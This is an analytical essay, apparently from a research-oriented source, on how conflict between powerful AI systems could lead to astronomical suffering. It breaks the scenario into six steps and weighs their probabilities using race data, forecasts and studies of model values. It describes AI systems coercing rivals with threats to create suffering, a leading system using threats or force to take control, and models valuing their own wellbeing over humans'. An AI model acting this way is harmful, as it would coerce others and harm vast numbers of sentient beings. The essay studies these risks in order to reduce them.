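# The steps from AI conflict to astronomical suffering, and how likely they are together

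## The six steps and the argument built on them

An s-risk, short for "suffering risk", is a risk of suffering on an astronomical scale, far more than has existed on Earth so far. A small group of researchers studies how advanced artificial intelligence could cause this, and one route they discuss is conflict between AI systems. In this scenario, two powerful AI systems with different goals bargain, and one threatens to create suffering unless the other gives way. The other refuses, and the first carries out the threat, using enough resources to make the suffering astronomical. Sceptics answer that this outcome is very improbable because it requires many steps, each of them uncertain. Whether they are right depends on what the steps are and how their probabilities combine.

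### What counts as an s-risk

Authors use two different thresholds for "astronomical" suffering. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), an overview of AI dangers, uses an absolute threshold of suffering that could vastly exceed all the suffering in human history, possibly across trillions of sentient beings. In *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, Anthony DiGiovanni of the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a research organisation that tries to reduce s-risks, connects populations of that size with space settlement and digital minds. He adds that philosophers dispute whether digital minds could suffer.

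Lukas Gloor's *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems* (2018) uses a relative threshold. The suffering has to be significant compared with the expected future suffering that people today can influence.

Suppose a conflict leaves a thousand planets that each go through as much suffering as Earth has in its whole history. This exceeds the absolute threshold a thousand times over, but it would not meet the relative threshold for someone who already expects a typical future to contain millions of such planets. Under the relative definition, the chance of an s-risk from AI conflict therefore depends on what one expects from the rest of the future. This makes the absolute definition easier to use when estimating the likelihood of a particular chain of events. Neither definition requires the future to be bad overall. Gloor, for example, counts as an s-risk a future with an astronomically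 large population in which 99% of individuals are very well off and 1% suffer greatly.

DiGiovanni separates incidental s-risks, where suffering is a side effect of some other project (as in forced computational labour by digital beings), from agential ones, where an intelligent being causes the suffering on purpose. A third class, natural s-risks, involves no agent. Suffering that follows from a threat is agential because whoever creates it does so deliberately, even though they may place no value on it and may even prefer that it had not been necessary. DiGiovanni lists two other ways AI systems could come to cause suffering on purpose, neither of which requires a threat. Training could select for spiteful or vengeful preferences, or an attempt to teach a system to reduce suffering could narrowly fail and produce one that increases it.

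### From a threat to a catastrophe

A threat here is a declared plan to make another party worse off unless it concedes something. Suppose a homeowner owes a builder £2,000 and says he will fight the bill in court unless the builder accepts £1,500. The homeowner is the threatener and the builder is the target. If the builder refuses and the homeowner goes to court, the result is an executed threat.

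Suppose, with invented figures, that court costs each of them £1,000 and the judge awards the full bill. The homeowner then loses £3,000 and the builder keeps £1,000. Both would have been better off with any settlement between those two sums. This is a bargaining failure, an outcome that all the parties like less than some agreement available to them. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines conflict itself in nearly this way, as any outcome off the Pareto frontier in a setting where the parties' goals neither coincide nor completely clash. An outcome is off the frontier when some alternative would make at least one party better off and nobody worse off.

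The homeowner made the threat to save £500. Once the builder has refused, going to court would cost the homeowner £1,000 and save him nothing, so he will not necessarily carry out the threat.

With AI systems in place of the homeowner and the builder, and suffering in place of legal costs, an astronomical outcome needs six things:

1. Several powerful AI systems exist at the same time and none can simply impose its will on the others (a multipolar world). A singleton, meaning a single system or authority in control of everything important, has no comparable rival to bargain with.
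2. At least one of these systems cares about suffering, either for its own sake or on behalf of the people it serves. Otherwise the prospect of suffering gives nobody a reason to concede.
3. A threatener chooses suffering as the content of its threat, in preference to other harms such as the destruction of resources that the target wants.
4. Bargaining fails: the target does not give in, and the two find no other agreement.
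5. The threatener executes the threat.
6. The suffering that follows is astronomical in scale.

No author seems to have published these six steps as one list, and they come from separate discussions. DiGiovanni, for instance, discusses failed compromise and the deliberate creation of suffering in one short passage, competition between AI systems in another, and the size of future populations in a third. This may be partly because people in the field distrust detailed scenarios. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Risk factors for s-risks* describes thinking about individual scenarios as "highly speculative" and looks instead for general conditions that would make s-risks more likely or more severe.

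### How the probabilities combine

The list is a conjunctive model, meaning that the outcome happens only if every condition holds. In a disjunctive model, any one condition is enough. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, a short explainer from the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that a conjunctive disaster can be no more probable than its least probable condition, while a disjunctive disaster is at least as probable as its most probable condition.

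For the six steps the exact formula is the chain rule:

P(all six) = P(1) × P(2 given 1) × P(3 given 1 and 2) × ... × P(6 given 1 to 5)

Each factor after the first is a conditional probability, the probability of a step given that the earlier steps have happened. The probability that two things both happen is the probability of the first multiplied by the probability of the second given that the first has happened. We can then treat that pair as a single event and combine it with the third step in the same way. Repeating this through the sixth step gives the rule.

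The chain rule holds for any six events, however they are related. Replacing P(3 given 1 and 2) with P(3) is correct only if the first two steps happening doesn't change the probability of the third. If two steps have a 10% probability each (invented figures again), their joint probability is 1% if they are unrelated and 10% if the second always happens when the first does.

Researchers have modelled AI catastrophe in both ways. According to the explainer, Joseph Carlsmith treats existential risk from power-seeking AI as a conjunction, also of six conditions, while Nate Soares treats the risk from advanced AI as a disjunction. *What are the odds?* (2025) examines a more recent conjunctive model by Cappelen and colleagues, in which catastrophe requires four layers of protection to fail: a technical barrier to extremely powerful AI, a ban on developing it, AI goals that happen not to lead to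 humanity's destruction, and human oversight that can detect and disable dangerous systems. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) takes the disjunctive view, holding that AI poses several credible and independent catastrophic risks and that a technical solution to alignment would, by itself, eliminate only one of them.

These models contradict each other less than they seem to. A single route to disaster usually has several steps, and there may be several routes. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* calls both types simplifications because a real disaster might happen if two conditions hold together, or if a third holds alone. Gloor writes that each pathway to astronomical suffering may look unlikely, but "the risks are disjunctive", and people tend to underestimate the probability of disjunctive events. If he is right, a tiny product for the six steps would mean that the conflict route is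 improbable. It would not change the probability of near misses in training, spiteful systems or incidental suffering.

### The sceptical argument

Even generous guesses for each step multiply to a small probability. If each of the six steps has a conditional probability of one half, the product is about 1.6%. If each has a conditional probability of 20%, it is roughly 1 in 16,000. These inputs are illustrations, not estimates, and the calculation proves little by itself because the result depends entirely on them. A careful sceptic accepts the chain rule, doesn't assume the steps are independent, and argues that the conditional probabilities stay low even after the earlier steps have happened.

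The first reason is motive. Most of the goals an AI system could have give it no reason to cause or prevent suffering, as DiGiovanni himself says, and most intelligent agents will want to spend their resources on something else. A threatener also needs a target that cares about suffering, and it has to choose suffering over other harms that might serve its purpose just as well.

Next, carrying out a threat is wasteful for everyone involved, and systems capable of causing astronomical suffering should also be able to recognise this and settle. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* gives this sceptical argument some support, noting that AI systems could search a wider range of possible settlements, monitor agreements and act as mediators. But the paper also warns that more capable systems may bring harder cooperation problems, much as adults can stop children from fighting and still fight one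 another.

There is also an asymmetry between very good and very bad futures, stated most clearly in a comment under Gloor's post. A reader asked whether anyone had tried to put probabilities on the outcomes in his map of possible AI futures. The commenter replied, "Not in any principled way, no," but added that very good outcomes seem a lot more likely than very bad ones, because a future civilisation would want to bring them about, whereas for the very bad ones things have to go wrong "in very specific ways". The commenter is almost certainly Gloor, since the question was about his map and the reply adds a caveat to the distinction between moral views on which he built the post. The sceptics' best argument therefore appears to come from someone who argues for working on s-risks. It is an informal judgement, with no model behind it, and it covers only the extremes. The commenter considers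 it reasonable to treat moderately good and moderately bad futures as similarly likely.

Finally, DiGiovanni lists the absence of direct empirical evidence among the general reasons to expect s-risks to be very improbable. Reflective Altruism's *Epistemics (Part 10)* makes a related objection to what it calls the "nontrivial probability gambit", in which someone assigns a modest-looking probability to a strong and implausible claim, offers no substantial new evidence for it, and then relies on the enormous stakes to make the case. One of the post's targets is an argument about the "time of perils", the hypothesis that humanity is passing through an unusually dangerous period that will end, but the objection applies equally to AI conflict. Assigning 50% to a step nobody has data on is a substantive claim, even though it can feel neutral, and the 1.6% above comes from multiplying six such probabilities.

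*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets a comparable standard for extinction scenarios. It requires separate explanations for the initial failure, its spread, the failure of a protective barrier and the loss of any realistic chance of recovery, and it gives no probability for the whole scenario. Anyone who argues that the conflict scenario deserves much weight should likewise explain each of the six steps.

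### Suffering that none of the parties wants

The asymmetry between good and bad futures depends on what agents want. Conflict complicates it, because a party to a conflict can deliberately create suffering as a tactic without wanting it for its own sake. This is CLR's central concern. DiGiovanni argues that AI systems with different goals may do this when they fail to reach a compromise, and he compares the result with the suffering that wars have caused. He accepts that each system would have an incentive to avoid this outcome, which is worse for everyone after the fact, but states have the same incentive and still go to war. To the extent that superhuman AI systems behave like rational players in the game-theoretic sense, he expects the known causes of war between rational parties to apply to them too.

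Gloor points to a precedent in the history of sieges, where attackers have sometimes promised to spare civilians from torture if the defenders surrendered. The precedent answers the sceptic's point about motive fairly well, since a commander could have a reason to inflict suffering without being a sadist. It does much less to answer the point about evidence, because it concerns human armies and gives no evidence of how AI systems would bargain.

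The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR)'s *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) still describes the organization's research as mainly about reducing conflict and promoting cooperation in interactions that involve powerful AI systems. One of its two current agendas deals with "safe Pareto improvements", changes to the parties' bargaining strategies that leave all of them better off whatever strategies they started with. CLR considers these an unusually robust protection against catastrophic conflict, but says that nothing guarantees AI systems would adopt them. The other agenda studies how harmful "personas" emerge in language models, which could lead to bad outcomes even without bargaining.

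People who work on s-risks disagree about how likely they are. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, argued that s-risks are comparable to extinction risks in both severity and probability. DiGiovanni thinks the worst s-risks are much less likely than extinction. His case for working on s-risks requires only that the worst outcomes are not too unlikely to matter in practice, because it rests on expected suffering, which is the probability multiplied by the amount. To dismiss the conflict scenario, a sceptic therefore has to show that the combined probability of the six steps is small enough to offset the scale of the sixth. A probability of one in 16,000 might not be small enough for someone who gives severe suffering great moral weight.

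## Whether there will be several powerful AI systems

The first step requires at least two parties, each able to hurt the other and neither able to disarm the other at once. If one party needed a year to disarm its rival, the rival could still threaten it during that year. The parties don't have to be equally strong. A country with a few dozen nuclear weapons can bargain with one that has thousands, as long as the larger power can't be sure of destroying all of the smaller one's weapons in a first strike.

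AI systems count as separate parties if their goals differ and no one can enforce a decision when they disagree, so the number of parties may differ from the number of AI products. A company might run a million copies of one model, and if they all share the same goals, they are one party. Different models under one government are also one party if the government can settle any dispute between them by giving an order. But two rival governments that each run copies of the same model make two parties, provided the copies serve the government that runs them.

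*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of a singleton, which also requires that the authority at the top can prevent threats to its own supremacy. A world government could be a singleton, and so could a group of AI systems with different goals, if they had all submitted to one set of rules that none of them could break.

### How one system could end up in control

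The best-known way for one developer to get far ahead of all the others is an intelligence explosion. In this scenario, AI systems take over AI research, and their improvements make them better researchers. Progress speeds up so much that a small head start grows into a large lead. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists AI-enabled autocracies among the challenges such an explosion would bring.

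The leader might then have a decisive strategic advantage, which *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) defines as the ability to secure its preferred outcomes "across all levers of power" and to keep that position indefinitely. According to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, the leader could use this advantage to stop all other AI programmes, through threats or military force. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes this as a change from anarchy, where no authority stands above states, to hierarchy. It also says that superintelligence might develop slowly enough for states and societies to adapt.

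Rivals could also merge by agreement. Other countries might agree to limit their AI programmes if the leading power promises to leave them alone and share the benefits of superintelligence. AI systems could make a similar deal by building a joint successor that pursues a mixture of their goals. But the parties have to negotiate a merger while they are still separate, so a multipolar period would come first, and they could threaten each other during the negotiation.

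In a 2017 discussion of s-risks on the forum LessWrong, one commenter argued that superintelligence makes large-scale conflict less likely, because multipolar situations would be very short-lived or never arise. Kaj Sotala, who co-wrote the 2017 paper on s-risks, found this plausible but not obvious. He wrote that humans are superintelligent compared with chimpanzees but have still formed a multipolar civilisation. The commenter replied that an intelligence explosion would most likely produce a singleton.

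Sotala's example shows that being far cleverer than another species doesn't turn a group into a single agent. The example is weaker against the commenter's reply, which is about the gap in ability between one AI system and the next. Humans have roughly similar abilities, and no human has been able to copy himself or redesign his own brain. If one tribe had managed to do so a few years before the others, human history might have been much less multipolar.

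### What could keep several systems in existence

Developers use similar methods and learn from one another, and some may get a trained model through theft or a leak, without paying to train it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* mentions the fear of being overtaken by rivals, and a government with that fear may keep funding its own programme even when it is clearly behind. It may also have nuclear weapons, which a rival's better AI system doesn't automatically remove.

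In *Why Altruists Should Perhaps Not Prioritize Artificial Intelligence*, Magnus Vinding objects to the idea that one system could suddenly take over. He distinguishes cognitive ability from the ability to achieve goals, which also depends on machines, energy and the wider economy. If everybody had an IQ of 200 tomorrow, cars would be no faster and power stations no more efficient. Most of these machines already reach 15 to 40% of their maximum physical efficiency, so their efficiency can double a couple of times at most. This is a good reason to doubt that a clever program could outproduce the world within weeks. The argument is weaker if the leading system belongs to a large state that already has an industrial base, or if the system can disable its rivals' weapons without building much.

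Distance could keep several powers in existence even after one AI system has won on Earth. Nothing travels faster than light, so a power can't disarm a rival 100 light-years away in less than a century, and making an offer and getting a reply takes at least two centuries. A civilisation that spreads over such distances might also split into parties with different goals, unless it can keep its branches loyal.

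### How close the race is now

In July 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, published an analysis of how long each leading model had stayed on top of its Capabilities Index, which combines results from more than 50 benchmarks. GPT-4 led for 352 days after its release in March 2023. From February 2024 to June 2026, 17 more models led, for a median of about seven weeks.

The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reported that the lead had "changed hands 17 times", but that count includes changes between models from the same company. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days and OpenAI's o1 then led for another 98, so the company stayed in front for more than six months. Epoch also counts any higher score as a change of leader, even when the difference is within the margin of error. It says that several leads would last moderately longer if it counted only statistically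 significant changes.

The lag between the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and the best models overall gives some idea of how quickly other developers can catch up. Edwards and Emberson of Epoch AI found in May 2026 that this lag averaged four months. They counted an open model as caught up when the older leader was no longer significantly better. If the open model has to score higher, the lag is six months. The true lag may be longer because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and leading companies don't always release their most capable systems.

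The gap between states is wider than the gap between companies. According to another analysis by Epoch AI, Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to December 2025, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Every frontier model in that period came from the United States. If the US government took control of the American laboratories, a race between several companies would become a race between two states, and the companies' shorter leads over each other would no longer matter much.

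These figures show a close race, but we can't tell from them who will hold power later. A benchmark score doesn't measure control over weapons, factories or computing power. A lag of a few weeks can also grow or shrink a lot once research speeds up. Suppose that automated research makes progress ten times faster (an invented figure). If the leader speeds up seven weeks before its rival, it does 70 weeks' worth of research at today's pace before the rival speeds up too. If both speed up on the same day with the rival seven weeks behind, the rival can do those seven weeks' worth of research in about five days.

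### Whether automated research would widen the leads

Mikhail Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, models this kind of acceleration with a "recursive reproduction number":

R = χa / σ

Here *a* is the amount by which better AI research ability raises the productivity of later research, χ is the share of that gain that survives the development process, and σ is the rate at which further progress gets harder. The effects of an improvement grow from one development cycle to the next if R is above 1 and fade if it is below 1. More computing power or more researchers will speed up progress, but in the basic model they don't change R.

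The time it takes to build a successor system also limits the acceleration. However fast the research is, a gain can grow by at most a factor of R per development cycle. If R is 1.5 and a cycle takes six months (both numbers are invented), a small gain takes at least ten months to double.

Burtsev then adds several laboratories that learn from one another, and shows that the whole group can be self-amplifying even when no single laboratory would be. We can also use his equations to work out how the gap between two identical laboratories with equal delays changes. Let *k* be the strength of the feedback inside each laboratory, and *m* the strength of what each gains from the other, both divided by σ. The pair's improvements compound if *k* + *m* is greater than 1. Subtracting one laboratory's equation from the other's shows that the gap grows only if *k* − *m* is greater than 1.

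Suppose *k* is 0.6 and *m* is 0.5. The sum is 1.1, so progress compounds, but the difference is only 0.1 and the follower catches up. With *k* at 1.3 and *m* at 0.1, the difference is 1.2 and the leader pulls away. These examples, also illustrative, show that an intelligence explosion doesn't have to end in a singleton. Whether it does depends a lot on how well the leader can keep its improvements to itself.

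Automating AI research might make it easier for a leading laboratory to keep its lead. People who change jobs carry knowledge from one company to another, but Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* points out that AI systems that do research will presumably not be tempted to leave and start a competitor. The same article says that limits on how much research can run in parallel could slow or prevent an intelligence explosion.

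A lead may also shrink. In Burtsev's model, progress becomes harder as a research approach nears its limits, R falls below 1 and the self-amplification ends, which could give followers time to catch up. A model from the think tank RAND compares blocs by their technology, their use of AI and their accumulated hardware and capital. Under some conditions competitors converge, and under others falling behind becomes essentially permanent. But even a permanent economic lead doesn't necessarily give a bloc the power to disarm its rivals, so a bloc that can never catch up may still be able to do a great deal of harm.

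Nobody has measured these feedbacks well enough to say which case applies. Burtsev calls his scenarios conditional demonstrations and says that existing evaluations don't yet show how much an improvement in AI research ability raises the productivity of later AI development. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) also says the feedbacks are poorly understood, and that physical work, such as manufacturing better chips, is likely to dampen them.

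### Published probabilities

A few people and forecasting sites have estimated the probability of something close to this step. The closest match is the Metaculus question *Will transformative AI result in a singleton*, because it assumes that transformative AI arrives and offers a multipolar world as the alternative. Its community prediction is a median of 50% from 51 forecasters, with a displayed range of 21% to 85%. The question's headline gives no date, so one forecaster may be thinking of the first year after transformative AI while another is thinking of the final outcome. With such a wide range, the 50% median is mostly a sign that the forecasters disagree.

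Jacy Anthis (2021), in *My Answers to the Big Questions*, a list of his personal probabilities, gives a 75% chance of a "unipolar AI takeoff", meaning that there will be only one superintelligence for long enough that it becomes more powerful than any single government. He raised the figure from 65% to 70% in 2023 and to 75% in 2024 because he had come to expect advanced AI sooner. A small market on the prediction site Manifold, *There will be only one superintelligence for a sufficiently long period*, uses his wording and stood at 64% in April 2025.

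The remaining 25% or 36% includes futures in which nobody builds a superintelligence, so it is not the probability of a multipolar world. The first step could also hold even if the prediction came true, because a system more powerful than any single government may still be weaker than several governments together, or unable to disarm one of them quickly.

The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, surveyed foreign policy experts in the spring of 2026 and received 362 responses. Brandt and Segal's *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power by 2035* reports that 46% expected the ability to build frontier AI to be concentrated in 2035, while 54% expected it to spread to dozens of states and other actors. Their *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways* suggests that the first group expects frontier AI to remain expensive, while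 the second expects breakthroughs that make it cheap. The survey defined "concentrated" as two or three actors and offered no option for a single one, so both answers describe a world with several developers, and the 46% is not a probability of a singleton. The survey also asked who could build frontier AI, not who could resist whom.

None of these sources gives a probability for exactly this step. For what they are worth, they suggest that the chance of several powerful AI systems is uncertain but not remote. A sceptic who thinks the combined probability of all six steps is very low will therefore have to argue mostly that the later steps are unlikely.

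### A brief rivalry and a distant rival

Suppose several AI systems compete for six months before one takes control of everything. In the Manifold market, this counts against a unipolar takeoff if the second superintelligence appears before the first has become more powerful than any single government, whatever happens afterwards. The six months matter for the conflict scenario if they are long enough for one party to make a threat and another to refuse it, and AI systems might negotiate much faster than governments do.

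However, a short rivalry on Earth would probably end before any party had the resources to cause suffering on an astronomical scale. The eventual winner could acquire those resources later, but by then it would no longer need to threaten anyone. A brief multipolar period therefore satisfies the first step but makes the last two less likely, unless the winner has bound itself in advance to carry out its threats.

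The opposite case is a singleton that controls Earth and its surroundings for a long time and then meets a rival, perhaps an alien civilisation or a distant branch of its own that has developed different goals. Anthis puts the probability that there are no aliens or distinguishable alien materials within 100 light-years at 64%. The remaining 36% includes cases where the only aliens are microbes, so it doesn't estimate the chance of meeting a powerful rival. Such a meeting would satisfy the first step even if every forecast of a singleton had come true. Both parties might already control enormous resources, and one could create the suffering it had threatened in its own territory, where the other could not quickly stop it.

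The probability of the first step is therefore the probability of an early rivalry plus the probability that a rival appears only later. If an early rivalry has a probability of 40%, and a singleton that never faced one has a 10% chance of meeting a rival later (invented figures again), the total is 40% + 60% × 10%, or 46%. The two cases should still have separate estimates for the remaining steps, partly because a close race on Earth could also make bargaining more likely to fail, while distant rivals might have centuries to negotiate.

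## A target that cares about suffering, and suffering as the chosen threat

An AI system can use suffering as a threat only against a party that cares about suffering. The homeowner's threat of a court case gave the builder a reason to settle because the builder wanted to keep his money. If the homeowner had threatened to burn down their own garden shed, the builder would have had no reason to settle. The second and third steps therefore depend on how strongly the target dislikes suffering, compared with the other losses a threatener could inflict on it.

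### Which targets would give way

A threatener can threaten people who already exist, or it can threaten to create new minds and make them suffer. An AI system will respond to a threat against the people it serves if it is loyal to them. But the people alive today are less than a tenth of all the humans who have ever lived, so a threat of astronomical suffering almost has to involve new minds in far greater numbers. A target will give in to such a threat only if it cares about suffering in minds it has no tie to, or if it regards copies of its own people as its own people.

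The threatener also has to know or guess what the target values. It might waste a threat on a system that is indifferent to suffering but that it mistakes for a caring one. It might not threaten a caring system that hides its concern, or a system that has changed its own values to be harder to threaten.

An AI system aligned with human values is the most obvious target. Sotala and Gloor reviewed moral views ranging from utilitarianism to rights-based theories and argued that nearly all plausible ones give some reason to prevent astronomical suffering. The views differ in how much a believer would concede. A classical utilitarian thinks 10^20 miserable lives are exactly as bad as 10^20 happy lives are good, and would accept the misery if refusing to concede allowed even more happiness. Someone who thinks no amount of happiness can make up for torture might concede almost everything.

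People show less concern for suffering in practice than their moral theories imply they should. Sotala and Gloor cite an estimate that humans slaughtered 68 billion animals for food in 2012. An AI system that copied the concern people show in practice might therefore barely react to a threat against minds unlike ours. This indifference offers only limited protection, because the threatener can make its victims as humanlike as it needs to.

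An AI system might also end up with only part of human values. Sotala and Gloor discuss one that cares only about humans and sufficiently humanlike minds. They raise it as a source of incidental suffering, since it could run huge numbers of worker programs without considering whether they feel pain. It would still give in to threats against the minds it cares about. A system with only some human values could even be easier to coerce than one with all of them. Many people who hate suffering also hate giving in to blackmail, and a system that had picked up only the hatred of suffering would lack that resistance.

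If the AI system does what some human group wants, the group's concerns matter and the system's own may not. There is some reason to expect people to care only weakly about strangers. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay on whether future people will aim at what is good, estimates that the world's billionaires could earn about $800 billion a year from their wealth without spending the principal, and that they give away about $50 billion, or 6%. Giving to charity isn't the same as conceding to a threat, and people may feel more responsible for suffering that would follow directly from their own refusal. Still, a government that cares mostly about its own citizens might let a rival do what it liked to unrelated digital minds. The rival could then threaten simulated copies of the citizens, or put pressure on a minority inside the country that does care about strangers.

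Two AI systems that are indifferent to all minds could fight a very destructive war, which might cause suffering by accident, but neither would gain anything by threatening to cause it. The conflict scenario therefore needs a target that cares about suffering. The threatener can be indifferent, and the scenario is most plausible if it is.

### Christiano and Dai on civilisations that hate suffering

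It follows that hatred of suffering can attract threats to create it. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, took this idea furthest. He wrote in the 2017 LessWrong discussion of s-risks that "almost all s-risks occur precisely because of civilizations that hate suffering". Of the scenarios then under discussion, conflict seemed to him almost the only plausible route to deliberately maximised suffering. He concluded that someone who cares only about suffering can't assume that a civilisation descended from ours would be good to have around just because humans hate suffering so much.

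Wei Dai, another participant, found it just as plausible that such civilisations reduce the total amount of suffering. He had earlier suggested that they might do so by building an aligned AI system that settles the universe and stops astronomical suffering of alien origin. He preferred to keep civilisation going until someone could answer the question properly, since a well-designed AI system could take its time considering it and then act on the answer. Christiano accepted that even modest moral uncertainty could justify waiting, but he thought someone already committed to caring only about suffering could not give this reply.

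Dai disputed the net effect of hating suffering, which also includes the suffering that a caring civilisation would prevent. He didn't dispute that this hatred can invite threats. That narrower point is sound, and it is the only one that matters for the six steps.

Christiano's "almost all" is a much stronger claim. The worker programs that Sotala and Gloor describe could suffer in astronomical numbers even if no one hated suffering, so the claim holds only if deliberately maximised suffering is bad enough to outweigh theirs. It might be, since a mind built to suffer as much as possible could suffer far more than one built to work. Neither Christiano nor Dai gave numbers for this comparison.

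### What current models appear to value

Several recent studies have tried to measure what language models value. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) had 23 models choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They used these choices to fit a utility to each outcome. The larger models' choices were quite consistent. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which the model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

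The researchers worked out exchange rates from choices between different numbers of lives. The choices of OpenAI's GPT-4o implied that it valued one Japanese life as much as roughly ten American lives, and its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. If an AI system with such values were the target of a threat, threatening to harm some victims would be more effective than threatening to harm others.

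The curve they fitted to these choices also has a consequence for threats. For a number N of lives or other units, it was

U(N) = a ln(N) + b

where *a* and *b* are constants for each kind of unit. On this curve, every tenfold increase in N adds the same amount of utility. If a target's aversion to suffering followed the same shape, going from a million victims to a trillion would add only as much as going from one victim to a million. A threatener would then gain little from making a large threat astronomical. But the curve describes choices about lives and wellbeing, and there is no good reason to extend it to trillions of suffering minds. A consistent utilitarian target would count each victim equally.

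*HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) came closer to measuring concern for minds that a model has no tie to. Nine models directed tractors in a simulated farm game. Whenever an animal blocked the way, the model could drive over it without penalty or go around it, which usually used 2 units of fuel from a starting supply of about 200. When the instructions listed moral conduct as a scored goal but didn't mention animals, GPT-5.6 Terra drove over 3 of the 712 animals it met and GPT-4o mini drove over 162 of 164. All nine models avoided rocks, which damage the tractor, so they understood the choice.

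When the researchers removed the moral goal, the six models that reason before answering and whose results could be compared across both conditions drove over at least 84% of the animals. Five of them had previously driven over fewer than 6%. Claude Sonnet 5 also drove over more animals when a detour used more fuel, 17% at 1 unit and 39% at 8 units.

These results are relevant to the second step because a target that gives in to a threat also accepts a loss to prevent harm. They suggest that a system's concern for strangers could depend heavily on one line from its operator. But the models in the game would have caused the harm themselves, and a system that accepts a loss to avoid killing an animal might still refuse to give in to someone else who threatens to kill one.

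The kind of mind being threatened also matters. *Speciesism in AI* (2025) found that models reliably recognise statements that discriminate against animals but mostly don't judge them wrong. In one of its tests, models often went along with statements about pigs, cows and chickens but almost always refused for cats, dogs or dolphins. By contrast, all nine models in HarvestBench drove over wild animals more often than farm animals. The two studies' categories don't match exactly, but a threatener would struggle to predict from either study which victims would most influence a given model.

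A stated preference also may not work as an incentive. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) had seven models rank outcomes such as saving the lives of people of different nationalities. They then gave the models writing tasks and promised that a sponsor would fund one of these outcomes if the work won a competition. Judges who didn't know about the promise preferred the work done for a highly ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The corresponding figure was 76.8% when the models were simply encouraged to try hard, so they were able to do better work.

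This is some evidence against the idea that threatening what such a model claims to value would influence it. The evidence isn't strong, because the experiment offered rewards, made no threats and measured only the quality of writing. In another condition, the models produced worse work when success would fund something harmful. Judges preferred that work to work done with no such consequence only 40.5% of the time, so the models weren't indifferent to every outcome.

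*AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) avoided relying on stated preferences by making 20 models carry out, or at least begin, the tasks they chose. More capable models again had stronger and more coherent preferences. The models preferred creative work to tedious work and avoided questions whose honest answer the user wouldn't like, but none of this measures concern about suffering.

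All of these studies tested language models in short, artificial situations. The parties to an astronomical conflict would have far more power, and developers might train them very differently. The trend towards coherence is modest evidence that later systems will have fairly stable preferences, but hardly any evidence about whether they will dislike suffering. Leaving out a single instruction changed the behaviour of current models almost completely.

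### Harm to the target per unit of cost

Even if the target cares about suffering, a threatener could instead threaten to seize or destroy some of the target's resources. A rational threatener will compare how much each threat would hurt the target with how many resources it would take to carry out. Seizing resources has an advantage here because the threatener can keep what it captures, which helps offset what it uses. Creating suffering uses up energy and computing power that the threatener could have used for its own goals.

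Suppose, with invented numbers, that the threatener can use up a net 10 units of resources to either seize 30 units from the target, destroy 40 units, or create 1,000 years of suffering in new minds.

How the harms compare depends on what the target values. A "balanced" target uses each unit of its resources to create 100 years of happy life, and considers a year of suffering as bad as a happy year is good. For this target, 1,000 years of suffering are as bad as losing 10 units. A "suffering-averse" target gets the same number of happy years from each unit but gives suffering ten times as much weight, so 1,000 years of it are as bad as losing 100 units.

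| Threat, at a net cost of 10 units | Loss to an indifferent target | Loss to a balanced target | Loss to a suffering-averse target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seize resources | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Destroy resources | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Create suffering | 0 | 10 | 100 |

Suffering is the least effective of the three threats against the balanced target but the most effective against the suffering-averse target. The ranking flips once the target gives a year of suffering more than four times the weight of a happy year.

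Suffering is a poor threat against the balanced target, even though that target cares a great deal about suffering, because the threatener and the target can turn resources into experience equally well. Each unit the threatener spends on suffering cancels one unit that the target spends on happiness. Destruction is more efficient whenever the threatener can destroy more than one unit of the target's resources for each unit it spends. A target therefore needs some asymmetry, in addition to its concern about suffering, to be especially exposed to threats of suffering.

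Forethought lists several possible sources of the asymmetry. Some moral views give suffering more weight than happiness. On others, good things can add up only to a certain limit, but bad things have no limit. A target that holds the second view and already has as many happy lives as it wants would hardly mind losing its spare resources, so a threat to destroy them would be weak. The target would also have plenty to hand over in exchange for preventing suffering.

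Suffering might also take fewer resources to produce than happiness. If the threatener could get 500 years of suffering from each unit in the example, even the balanced target would lose the equivalent of 50 units, and suffering would be the best threat against it. Carl Shulman, who took part in the same 2017 discussion as Christiano and Dai, agreed that pain is easier to increase with current technology. He attributed this to evolution. Animals seek pleasure, so selection worked against shortcuts to it, but they don't look for ways to hurt themselves, so there was no similar pressure against shortcuts to pain. He expected that full control over a biological or digital nervous system would make intense pleasures about as easy to produce as intense pains. That would remove this source of asymmetry for the systems that could carry out an astronomical threat.

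Defences could also change the ranking even if values stay the same. If the balanced target protects its territory so well that using up 10 units destroys only 5 of the target's and captures even fewer, then suffering becomes the threatener's best option, because it can create the suffering at home, where those defences don't reach. This makes threats of suffering more plausible between distant civilisations than between neighbours who can easily damage each other's property.

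### Reasons to choose a different threat

The example assumes that a threatener wants the most harm per unit of resources spent, but it may need much less. Suppose it demands 8 units. A believable threat to destroy 40 units is more than enough, and if the target gives way, the threatener never has to spend resources carrying out either threat. It might then prefer destruction for an unrelated reason, such as having the weapons ready.

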